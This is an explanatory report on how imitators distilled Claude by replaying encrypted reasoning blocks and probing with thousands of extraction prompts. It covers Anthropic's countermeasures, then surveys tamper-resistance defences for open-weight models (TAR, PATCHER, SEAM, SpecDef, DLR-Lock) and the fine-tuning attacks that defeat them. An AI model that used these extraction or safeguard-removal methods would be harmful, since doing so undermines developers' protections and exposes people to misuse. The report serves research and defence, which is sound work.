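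| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Did the same with selected users of coding tools |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Collected reasoning traces and had Claude clean them |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its own customers' sessions through Claude |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, roughly twelve times the February figure. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but bans had not stopped the copying. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic soon moved to a second pool.

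Daily limits on each account would have hindered Alibaba more than Moonshot. At its peak, Alibaba made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from just over 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. Moonshot spread almost 300,000 customer requests over ten days and 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day. A limit low enough to hinder Moonshot would have made Claude impractical for ordinary customers.

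Also in September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

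Query volume alone cannot establish that last claim, and some of the agencies' dates do not fit. They say that DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Neither Claude Sonnet 4.5 nor GPT-5 was on sale until after mid-2025, and DeepSeek released the original R1 in January 2025, so it could have used those two only for later models or updates.

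China's government has rejected the charges. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's claims in October, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

### The advice to alter answers quietly

The agencies recommended that US developers watch for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and share what they find with one another. They also advised developers to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data.

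Research gives little reason to think that altering outputs would do much against an imitator who cleans the data. The agencies themselves report that the Chinese companies run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Customers the provider flags by mistake also get worse answers without knowing why, so they have no reason to complain or try another service.

In June 2026 Anthropic apologised after a backlash over safeguards that silently downgraded Fable 5, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, the company said that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them, and that invisible ones had let it launch quickly with few false positives. It called this choice "the wrong tradeoff" and said users should be able to see which safeguards apply to them. The defences it described in October mostly block a request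 openly instead of spoiling the answer.

### Keeping reasoning where it was written

Claude's customers can read only a summary of a reasoning trace. They also receive the full trace in encrypted form, as a "thinking block", which their software sends back with the next message so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning.

This arrangement had a weakness because Claude can read the encrypted blocks even though the customer cannot, so anyone who found the right request could get Claude to write out the reasoning they contained. Moonshot and DeepSeek did this by saving blocks and sending them back in new sessions.

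According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the service now checks that each block of reasoning returns with the same system prompt, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the service returns an error or, if the customer chooses, removes the block. For some models, a second check allows only the account that created a block, or a linked account, to use it, so an imitator can no longer move blocks from a banned account to a new one. Anthropic also prevents older models with weaker protections from reading newer models' traces, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*.

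On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the check on earlier messages applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. This gap makes older accounts more valuable, and proxy services already use credentials stolen from legitimate customers. Anthropic closed the gap for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 by applying the check to every account.

The new check also causes problems for honest developers. Many programs shorten a long conversation by replacing its early messages with a summary, which the check treats as tampering. Developers of these programs have to change the software or drop the reasoning, which can make the model write much more to finish the same task.

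### Classifiers, bans and bills

Anthropic's second defence is a two-stage classifier that looks for attempts to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Such classifiers usually run a low-compute check on all traffic and a more careful one on whatever the first flags. Internal and outside testers attacked the classifier, and Anthropic fixed the weaknesses they found. It considers the result about as robust as its protections against bioweapons misuse, with a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent.

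A rate that low can still produce many mistakes, because most requests are legitimate. Suppose one request in a thousand is an extraction attempt and the classifier catches 95 per cent of them. Out of a million requests, it would correctly block 950. If it also blocked 0.1 per cent of the legitimate ones, that would add 999, so about half of the blocked requests would be legitimate.

Mistakes became more expensive for customers on 24 September, when Anthropic began charging for some blocked requests. The charge is meant to discourage trial and error. In one case, a company sent over 12,000 requests, each using a different extraction technique, and launched a larger campaign with the few that worked. If a share s of attempts succeeds, an answered query costs k and a blocked one costs b, the expected price of each extracted trace is

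$$k + b\,\frac{1-s}{s}.$$

When blocked requests are free, failed attempts cost the attacker nothing. When they are charged, an attacker who succeeds once in a hundred attempts also pays for an average of 99 failures per success. This works only on attackers who pay their own bills, because someone using a stolen card or API key passes the charge to the victim.

Anthropic has also become faster at closing accounts. The French technology site Clubic reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands, sometimes less than two hours after a campaign began. Anthropic tries to trace a whole network of accounts to one organisation and ban them all at once, rather than judge each account separately. It can also require users it suspects to prove their identity.

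Anthropic estimates in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) that its new methods have cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract by around 90 to 99 per cent.

Anthropic introduced the measures within a few months of one another, so this total does not show how much each contributed. The limits on thinking blocks probably had a large effect, since they protect what Anthropic measured. Anthropic had already strengthened its classifiers when it launched Fable 5 in June. The large campaigns continued into July, but they mainly targeted the older Opus models, so they are a poor test of the newer classifiers.

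The measures also cost Anthropic money. It says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. It does not know how long the defences will keep working against new techniques.

### What the remaining data could train

Cutting the data by 99 per cent sounds decisive, but its effect depends on how much an imitator needs. Let N be the number of exchanges a company would collect without the defences, r the proportion the defences remove, and u the share of the rest that makes usable training examples. The company is left with

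$$E = N(1-r)\,u.$$

Published distillations have used very different amounts of data. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 describes training six smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, roughly 600,000 of which involved reasoning. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on only 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google model, which roughly doubled its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam.

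The table applies Anthropic's range to the summer and spring campaigns, assuming, generously, that every exchange yields one usable example (u = 1).

| Company | Exchanges observed | Left after a 90% cut | Left after a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | 15.1 million | 1.51 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | 2.3 million | 230,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 1.21 million | 121,000 |
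| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 340,000 | 34,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 40,000 | 4,000 |

After a 90 per cent cut in exchanges, three of the five would still have more than the 800,000 examples used to train the models distilled from R1. After a 99 per cent cut, only Alibaba would, and it could fall short if fewer than 53 per cent of its remaining exchanges were usable. Even then, all five would have more examples than *s1* needed.

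Many exchanges were not examples of reasoning, because Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean traces and Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems. When a model works as an agent, one task may take dozens of exchanges. At 50 exchanges per task, 1.51 million exchanges would contain only about 30,000 complete tasks. The calculation also assumes that every company faces the same percentage cut, that a cut in tokens reduces exchanges by the same proportion, and that no company responds by sending more queries.

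The two published projects may also be too small to compare with large-scale copying. *s1* started with a student model that was already good at mathematics and selected its 1,000 examples from about 59,000. DeepSeek also discarded wrong or unreadable answers before training. A leading coding agent needs a much broader range of abilities, and training one probably takes far more data.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls quantity a crude measure of impact, because a teacher model's answers sometimes make the student model worse and using them well is itself a research problem. However, Anthropic's own experiments produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

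The cut is easier to understand as a delay. At Alibaba's peak rate of 3 million exchanges a day, collecting 800,000 exchanges took about six and a half hours. It would take nearly three days after a 90 per cent cut and about four weeks after a 99 per cent cut. A four-week delay matters when developers release new models every few months, especially if the imitator must keep its accounts active throughout. Even a 99 per cent cut would hardly matter to someone who needs only 1,000 good examples. None of these defences can recover data that the companies already have.

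### What escapes the defences

Imitators don't always have to question Claude themselves. According to Anthropic, SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts from data vendors. Other applications and routing services through which people used Claude had recorded the conversations and sold them. A classifier that looks for distillers' prompts could not have caught this, because the users had written the prompts for their own purposes. Real conversations also cover the wide range of tasks that an imitator wants.

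Anthropic says MiniMax went further and set up its own proxy service through a shell company. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic infers that MiniMax built it to collect users' exchanges. Binding reasoning to an account would stop a buyer of such logs from opening the encrypted traces elsewhere, but the buyer could still train on the visible answers, the code and the record of which tools Claude used.

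Visible answers are also enough for some kinds of copying, as Jiang found for programming and Javaheri and colleagues found for summarised mathematical reasoning. In the campaigns Anthropic described in February, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind an existing answer, which produces training data without revealing any hidden trace. Anthropic uses classifiers to look for such requests. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, to use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. These requests look like ordinary work, because many legitimate customers use models to grade or check text.

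An imitator can also switch providers. Zhipu first tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, but Anthropic's cyber safeguards thwarted the attempt. Zhipu's staff then turned to another US company's leading model and used the older Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the results, because they judged both models' safeguards to be weaker. Anthropic measures extraction only on its own platform, so a campaign that moves elsewhere appears in its figures as a success for its defenses. This is why the agencies want developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they see.

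### Theft, breach of contract or normal practice

Nobody in this dispute objects to developers distilling their own models. Fortune (2026) presented the February accusations as a disagreement over the line between theft and standard industry practice. Where that line falls depends on which part of the conduct is at issue.

Opening accounts with stolen cards or keys is fraud, whatever the account holder does next. Using Claude from China and training a competitor on its answers broke Anthropic's rules, which makes it a breach of contract. Calling the copying theft is harder to justify, because Anthropic still has its model and somebody paid for many of the answers. The argument for calling it theft is that Anthropic spent heavily to create the model's abilities, and the imitator gets much of their value for very little.

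It is awkward for American developers to make that case, because they trained their own models on other people's writing, often without asking. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books. The agencies' advisory also blurs the line between permitted and forbidden copying, because its list of models that Moonshot distilled includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download and build on.

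The US government treats large-scale distillation as a national security issue. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic argues that a student model does not inherit its teacher's safeguards. It cites Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which a US government centre assessed as the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. The assessment is a good reason to worry about GLM-5.3, but it does not show how much of the model's skill came from distillation. Anthropic also stands to gain commercially from weaker competitors, and it uses the campaigns to argue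 for chip export limits it already supported.

If Anthropic's account is right, the customers whose requests Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded have a clearer grievance. They thought they were using a Chinese model, but their data went to an American company. That would have wronged them even if Anthropic had permitted the distillation. The forwarded material included working credentials for a Russian government database and surveillance footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu.

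## How published weights are made to resist further training

A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot ban accounts or change an interface as Anthropic did, so they must add any protection before release. Researchers have tried training models against simulated attacks, making harmful training damage a model's other abilities, and making all further training slow or expensive.

In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) aimed to make harmful fine-tuning require so much data or computing that an attacker would rather start from scratch, while keeping the model useful for everything else. These early models were only harder to adapt and did not destroy themselves, despite the name.

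In a small experiment, Henderson and colleagues prepared a BERT-style model, an older and much smaller kind of language model, so that it largely failed to learn to identify people's gender but could still learn to classify their professions. Penalising the unwanted skill during preparation was not enough to make the attacker's task much harder, so the defender also had to simulate the attacker's fine-tuning and train against the result.

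### TAR: training against simulated attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* brought this approach to chat models in 2024 with a method named TAR, for "tampering attack resistance". The developer first applies an ordinary safeguard, such as circuit breaking, and then repeats four steps:

1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy on harmful data for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
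2. Measure how harmful the attacked copy has become.
3. Work out which change to the copy's weights would make it less harmful, and apply that change to the original weights.
4. In the same update, keep the original model's behaviour on harmless text close to what it was.

Written as a single objective, TAR looks for weights θ that minimise

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] \;+\; \lambda_{\text{ret}}\,L_{\text{ret}}(\theta).$$

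Here attack(θ) denotes the weights an attacker ends up with after starting from θ, and L_TR measures how harmful the resulting model is. The average is over several kinds of simulated attack. L_ret, which preserves utility, is the ordinary training loss on harmless text plus the squared distance between the model's internal activations and those it had before this training. The λs set the balance between the two losses.

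Step 3 involves a shortcut. Changing the original weights also changes the path the attack takes, and an exact calculation would have to follow that effect through all 64 steps. For an attack with only one step, θ′ = θ − η∇L_a(θ), where L_a is the attacker's loss, the exact gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{TR}}(\theta') = \big(I - \eta\,\nabla^2 L_a(\theta)\big)\,\nabla L_{\text{TR}}(\theta').$$

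TAR drops the term with the second derivatives, ∇²L_a, and uses only the gradient at the attacked weights. This makes the method computationally feasible for a model with billions of weights, but the approximation generally gets worse as the attack gets longer.

The defence also depends on how harm is measured. For hazardous knowledge, the researchers maximised the attacked model's entropy, which is its uncertainty about the next token. Entropy is 1.39 if a model gives four tokens a probability of 0.25 each, but only 0.17 if it gives one of them 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. The researchers chose this measure because, when they maximised the attacker's loss instead, the model learned to raise the loss sharply for only the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. With entropy, the simulated attacks eventually failed from start to finish.

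The researchers report these results for Llama 3 8B, as percentages of multiple-choice questions answered correctly. Guessing would score 25.

| Hazardous subject | General knowledge, before and after TAR | Hazardous knowledge, undefended model | Hazardous knowledge, TAR model after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 67.3 → 54.7 | 70.5 | 35.2 |
| Chemical security | 68.2 → 56.5 | 47.8 | 27.1 |
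| Cybersecurity | 68.2 → 60.7 | 46.4 | 28.6 |

The last column averages up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, so TAR withstood attacks much longer than those used in its training. The biosecurity average is still ten points above guessing because some attacks recovered much of the knowledge. The researchers acknowledge weaknesses against methods that train only a few weights, such as LoRA, and against some learning rates not used in TAR's training. General knowledge also falls by about 11 points on average, and few developers would want to release a model that much worse than the one they had trained.

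TAR did less to protect refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time against the TAR model and 72.5 per cent against the ordinary one. The TAR model's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of ten.

### Longer simulated attacks

An attacker may train for thousands of steps, but simulating an attack that long before every update would be far too expensive. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), published in June, gets round this by using each simulated attack many times. Its method, PATCHER, fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights as an "attack vector", δ. It then trains the original model for 1,000 steps to minimise

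$$L_{\text{def}}(\theta) = \alpha\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta) + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta),$$

where L_safe is the loss on safe answers to harmful requests, and α is one half. The model thus learns to refuse both as it is and with the attack added to its weights. The developer repeats the cycle 15 times, which takes 4,500 attack steps in all. A new 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 defence steps would take 4.5 million.

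The paper also gives a theoretical argument for longer simulations. Let σ be the relative error in the defender's gradient, T_train the length of the simulated attack and T_test the length of the real one. If the simulation is no longer than the real attack and the learning rate η is small,

$$\sigma \le \eta\,\big[M_-T_{\text{test}} + M_+G\,(T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}})\big] + O(\eta^2).$$

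M₋ and M₊ limit how sharply the gradients of the harmful and safe losses can change, and G limits the size of the first gradient relative to the second. A longer simulation shrinks the second term. The first term remains even when the simulation is as long as the attack, and it grows with the attack length T_test, so the guarantee is weaker against longer attacks. The proof also assumes that the attacker uses the same data and learning rate as the simulation.

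The researchers tested PATCHER mainly on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. The attacker fine-tuned the model for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 school maths problems. Harmful requests from one benchmark then succeeded 18.2 per cent of the time, compared with 56.0 per cent for a model with ordinary safety training. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in this test. PATCHER helped much less when the harmful examples came from a different dataset, Toxic-DPO, where the success rate was 71.4 per cent with PATCHER and 76.1 per cent without it. The protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew, perhaps because larger datasets send training along more varied paths than the simulations covered.

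Reusing an attack vector for longer weakens the defence. The success rate after the main attack was 18.2 per cent with a fresh vector every 1,000 steps, and 8.8 per cent with one every 200. PATCHER took only 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times as long when the attacks and the defence ran on separate chips.

PATCHER also made the model harder to jailbreak, although it trains the model only against changes to its weights. The success rate of an automated search for disruptive strings fell from 53.5 to 15.0 per cent. PAIR, in which another model keeps rewording the request, still succeeded 53.5 per cent of the time, down from 95.5.

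### SEAM: harmful training that damages the model

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) presents SEAM, a method that lets an attacker train the model but is designed to make the result useless.

Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and g_b the gradient on harmless ones. One small step of harmful training moves the weights from θ to θ − ηg_a. To a first approximation, the loss on harmless work then changes by

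$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta\, g_a\cdot g_b = -\eta\,\|g_a\|\,\|g_b\|\cos(g_a,g_b).$$

If the gradients point the same way, harmful training improves the model's other work too. If they point in opposite directions, the cosine is −1 and each step towards compliance makes the model worse at everything else. SEAM therefore trains the model to make the cosine as low as possible. Its full loss is

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{ul}}(\theta) + \alpha\,L_{\text{up}}(\theta) + \beta\,\cos\big(g_a(\theta),g_b(\theta)\big).$$

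L_ul, the "unlearning" term, pushes the model away from harmful answers, so that an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model. L_up rewards refusals of the same harmful requests, which Wang and colleagues found preserved the model's general abilities better than training on harmless examples. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe TAR and SEAM as sharing one basic form, a defence loss plus a weighted utility term. Both have proved vulnerable to simple attacks that involve no fine-tuning.

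Lowering the cosine requires knowing how the gradients themselves change as the weights change. For 7 billion weights, the full table of second derivatives would have 49 billion billion entries. SEAM avoids it by calculating each gradient twice, at θ and at a point a tiny distance ε away in a chosen direction v:

$$\nabla^2 L(\theta)\,v \approx \frac{\nabla L(\theta+\epsilon v)-\nabla L(\theta)}{\epsilon}.$$

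If ε is too large, the estimate is inaccurate, and if it is too small, rounding errors swamp the difference. Wang and colleagues chose 0.001.

Preparing Llama 2 7B in this way lowered its average score on four general benchmarks from 51.6 to 50.8 per cent, and the model could still learn harmless tasks about as well as before. In one test, the researchers prepared the model on seven categories of harmful content and attacked it with the remaining categories. The harmfulness score is a classifier's average rating of the answers, out of 100.

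| Attacker's learning rate | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | General score, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 5.0 | 3.8 | 50.9 |
| 0.00002 | 27.1 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| 0.00005 | 78.5 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
| 0.00008 | 79.2 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| 0.0001 | 79.6 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| 0.0002 | 77.5 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

Strong attacks ruined the model, as intended. When the researchers left out the cosine term, attacks no longer lowered the general score, so that term seems to cause the damage. But the gentlest attack narrowly succeeded against SEAM by the rule Wang and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper, which counts a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 while its general score stays above 30.

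Wang and colleagues also report that a ruined model is extremely hard to repair, but an attacker can return to the original download and try again with other settings, losing only one training run. SEAM's loss also controls the gradients only at the released weights, so an attacker who finds a path along which the two gradients soon stop opposing each other could avoid most of the damage. Wang and colleagues report that SEAM held up when they added harmless training to the attack, but they leave attacks designed to preserve the model's abilities mostly to future work.

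### What the learning rate can undo

Other defenders try to slow training itself. An example with one weight shows why this is difficult. Suppose that the attacker wants to move a weight w to 1, and that the loss is ½a(w − 1)². The number a is the curvature, which measures how steeply the loss bends. The gradient is a(w − 1), so each training step multiplies the remaining error by a fixed factor:

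$$w_{t+1}-1 = (1-\eta a)(w_t-1).$$

With a = 1 and a learning rate η of 0.1, the error shrinks by a tenth at each step and halves in about 7 steps. If the defender flattens the loss to a = 0.01, the error shrinks by a thousandth per step and takes about 693 steps to halve. But the attacker can raise the learning rate to 10, which brings ηa back to 0.1, so the error again halves in about 7 steps.

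Rosati and colleagues reject simple flattening for this reason and make the loss steeper instead. A steep loss forces the attacker to use a small learning rate, because training diverges once the learning rate η exceeds 2/a, where a is the curvature. With a single weight this achieves nothing, since the attacker lowers η and converges as fast as before. It can work when a model has many weights and only some directions are steep. Suppose a second weight has a curvature of 10,000 while the first keeps its curvature of 1. The learning rate must then stay below 0.0002, and at 0.0001 the error in the first weight takes about 6,930 steps to halve.

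Limited numerical precision is a further obstacle for the attacker, because a very small update may have no effect. Many language models stop learning when the learning rate is below about one in a million, according to Rosati and colleagues. If a defender makes the loss so steep that every higher rate fails, the attacker has no usable rate left.

### Spectral deformation

SpecDef, short for spectral deformation, is Rosati and colleagues' way of making the loss steep without changing the model's answers. Any weight matrix can be written W = UΣVᵀ, where U and V only rotate or reflect and Σ holds the singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches its input in different directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values by a big number α, giving a new set Σ̃, and inserts an extra layer C that cancels the change:

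$$W' = U\tilde\Sigma V^{\mathsf T}, \qquad C = U\,\Sigma\,\tilde\Sigma^{-1}U^{\mathsf T}, \qquad C\,W' = W.$$

SpecDef is like replacing a layer that doubles its input with one that multiplies it by 20,000 and another that divides the result by 10,000. The output is the same, but a tiny change to the second layer now has an enormous effect on it. Applying SpecDef to ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b takes less than 15 seconds.

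The researchers report that benchmark scores moved by no more than about a point. They applied SpecDef to five layers of a Llama model with 8 billion weights, from which another method had removed hazardous biology knowledge. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning restored that knowledge in 20 to 120 steps. With the multiplier α at 10,000, training diverged within about ten steps at every learning rate they tried. Smaller multipliers can speed up the attack. With the Muon optimiser and α at 1,000, the attacker reached the target in an average of 140 steps instead of 316.

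An attacker who knows about SpecDef can restore each original matrix by multiplying the altered one by the layer that cancels the change. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this and do not try to disguise the extra layers. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to any defence that inserts a matrix and its inverse between two linear layers. The attacker can compute the product and split it again in a standard way that does not depend on the defender's choices.

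### What the theorems establish

Rosati and colleagues say that SpecDef provably slows training, but their argument for this rests on a standard formula that proves less. If the loss has a maximum curvature of L, gradient descent is certain to find a point where the gradient is no larger than ε within

$$k = \frac{\big(L\,\|\theta_0-\theta_*\|\big)^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

steps, where ‖θ₀ − θ*‖ is the distance from the starting weights to the solution. Doubling L quadruples k. But k is a number of steps that is always enough, not a minimum. A larger L weakens the guarantee that training will be fast without proving that it will be slow. In the one-weight example, a curvature of 100 and a learning rate of 0.01 lead to the answer in a single step. They also prove that larger singular values raise a lower bound on the curvature, though that bound can fall to zero when the matrices involved are badly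 aligned. The evidence that SpecDef stops an unsuspecting attacker therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

Their result about undoing such defences is firmer. Let M be the largest singular value in a network of n layers. By inserting at most (k − 1)n extra linear layers, an attacker can reduce it to

$$M^{1/k}$$

without changing what the network computes. A stretch of 1,000,000, for instance, becomes three successive stretches of 100. The defender can multiply α by a thousand at no cost, and the attacker responds by adding a few more layers. In one experiment with a single altered layer, one extra layer restored normal training when α was 100,000, two when it was a million and three when it was a billion.

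SpecDef took more work to undo when Rosati and colleagues applied it to every layer of a small model. With α set to ten million, the attacker had to make the model about ten times larger, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. That would slow an attacker down but hardly stop one. This overhead is an upper limit, since merging the paired layers would reduce it.

The theorem covers defences that work by raising curvature through the weights. A companion theorem shows that, in a broad class of networks, only the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit. Rosati and colleagues conclude that every method of lengthening harmful training is open to the same attack. That conclusion relies partly on arguments rather than proofs, for example that high-loss traps that training cannot escape are rare and hard to find. It also leaves out defences that make each training step require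 more computation instead of increasing the number of steps.

Rosati and colleagues suggest that slowing training could still prevent accidents, such as a customer unintentionally weakening a model's refusals. But SpecDef obstructs harmless training just as much, so that customer could not fine-tune the model at all.

### DLR-Lock: making each training step expensive

Sakamoto and colleagues at Apple doubt that a defender can find resistant weights by training for them, because that means using optimisation to find weights where optimisation fails. They tested this by training a tiny image classifier with a reward for either moving far from its starting weights or having a steeper loss. Training never produced weights that were much farther away or had a much steeper loss while preserving the classifier's behaviour, although rescaling two layers by hand produces such weights easily. Neither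 quantity directly measures resistance to fine-tuning, so the experiment does not rule out methods like TAR, but it suggests a reason for their modest results.

The paper's own method, DLR-Lock, changes the network's structure instead. When a model is only answering questions, it can discard each layer's intermediate results once the next layer has used them. Training has to keep or recalculate them because it works backwards through the layers to find the gradient. A network with many thin layers can therefore run with little memory but need a lot of memory or extra computation to train.

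A language model alternates attention with blocks called MLPs, which hold a large share of its weights. DLR-Lock replaces each MLP with a chain of about 140 thin layers,

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + \alpha_i\,U_i\,\sigma\big(V_i\,\mathrm{norm}(h_i)\big).$$

Here h_i is a list of d numbers, V_i reduces it to r numbers, σ is a simple nonlinear function, U_i expands the result to d numbers, and α_i is a learned scale. Because r is much smaller than d, the chain has about as many weights as the original MLP. The developer trains each chain to imitate the block it replaces, then trains all the chains together to match the original model's output. If an attacker stores every intermediate result, the resources needed for training rise at least in proportion to d/r, under some simplifying assumptions. For d = 1,024 and r = 32, that ratio is 32.

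Attackers can avoid much of the memory use through checkpointing, which means storing only some results and recalculating the rest. Sakamoto and colleagues therefore allowed it in their main test, on a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights. The attacker's best result on the locked model took 4.8 times as many training tokens as the unlocked model needed to match it. Recalculation adds a third to the computing per token, so they estimate that the lock multiplies the computing an attacker needs by at least 4.8 × 4/3 = 6.4. The measured ratio in chip time was 109, but they note that the software was unoptimised and that this figure overstates the chip time an attacker would need.

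Most of the 6.4 comes from slower learning rather than from the extra work per step that the design guarantees. The 4.8 is the attacker's best result across four learning rates, and a better training recipe might reduce it.

Locking also made the model worse. Its score on MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 40.3 to 36.8 per cent, a loss of nearly a quarter of its margin over guessing. The researchers say a longer conversion narrows the gap. With specially written software, a locked 8-billion-weight model took 2.35 times as long to process 1,024-token inputs and 1.22 times as long to process 32,768-token inputs. Shorter chains reduce the delay but weaken the lock.

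Sakamoto and colleagues define a lock by how much it multiplies the cost of the attacker's cheapest method, including the cost of searching for good settings. Like Rosati and colleagues, they exclude attackers who can afford to train or distil a comparable model. An attacker with a smaller budget can still reverse the conversion by training ordinary MLPs to imitate the chains, which costs about as much as locking the model. That would be wasteful for a single task, but one group could do it once and publish the unlocked weights for everyone.

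Unlike TAR and SEAM, DLR-Lock does not need examples of the harm it is meant to prevent, so an attacker cannot get round it by choosing unfamiliar data. It also applies to every user, so a hospital adapting the model to its own records would face the same extra burden as an attacker.

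## Whether that resistance survives attackers who adapt

The developers of TAR, SEAM and similar defences mostly chose which attacks to test them against. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* concludes that TAR was the first method to withstand rigorous testing of this kind. Other researchers have since attacked the same defences with much more success. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but the best result in outside tests is resistance to several hundred training steps. The comparison is loose because one step can use dozens of examples. Even several thousand steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

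### Small changes that broke two defences

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025; first posted December 2024) retested TAR and RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's internal representations of harmful questions towards random noise. They attacked the weights that the developers had released, using only fine-tuning, which the developers had claimed both defences could resist. They compare such a limited claim to a household safe's TL-15 rating, which certifies resistance only to an expert with common burglary tools and 15 minutes.

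Qi and colleagues' simplest change was to run the same attack several times. They shuffled the training examples, which RepNoise's developers had always presented in the same order, and repeated the attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run left the model almost as harmful as one with no defence. They also repeated three attacks on TAR's protection against hazardous biology questions. TAR's developers had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third raised the model's score to only about 45 per cent. In the retest, the most successful run of each attack scored above 60 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent for the undefended model.

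An attacker needs only one good run, but a tester who runs an unreliable attack once will often record a success for the defence.

Other small changes mattered as much. Both defences failed more consistently when the researchers switched to a widely used training program. They found that TAR made the first few steps of some attacks very unstable, and they suspect this instability accounted for much of its protection. Starting the attack's training more gradually largely restored the biology score without noticeably more computation.

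TAR's developers had already found that LoRA got past their defence, but by Qi and colleagues' count, only two of the 28 attacks in the biology test used LoRA, and 20 were variations on one method with one dataset. An average over all 28 gives little weight to the most effective attack, which a real attacker would choose.

The format of a test can also hide what a model knows. The first TAR model scored about 25 per cent on hazardous biology in the standard test, no better than guessing. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45 per cent without any further training. TAR's developers released a second version without this weakness, but it was much worse at other work and often gave garbled answers to questions as basic as "What is microbiology?"

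| Test | Undefended model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU), correct | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School maths (GSM8K), correct | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval), correct | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 18.8% |

The developers had reported the loss of general knowledge, which was the mildest of these losses. Surprisingly, in the last row, a model answered more harmful requests with an added safeguard than without it. Qi and colleagues suggest that the extra training may have erased some of its earlier refusal behavior.

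They object to broad claims of durability that rest on a narrow set of attacks, but they do not conclude that the approach is hopeless. TAR made some attacks less reliable, and a better version might do more.

### Twenty-one models and nine attacks

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) included a search for good attack settings in the test. They used nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B with published defences, including TAR and circuit breaking. Six attacks trained the model on harmful examples, two trained it on harmless text, and one manipulated its internal representations without changing the weights.

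For each training attack on each model, software tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that preserved the model's general ability. If M is the original model and M_s is the model after an attack with settings s, the search looks for

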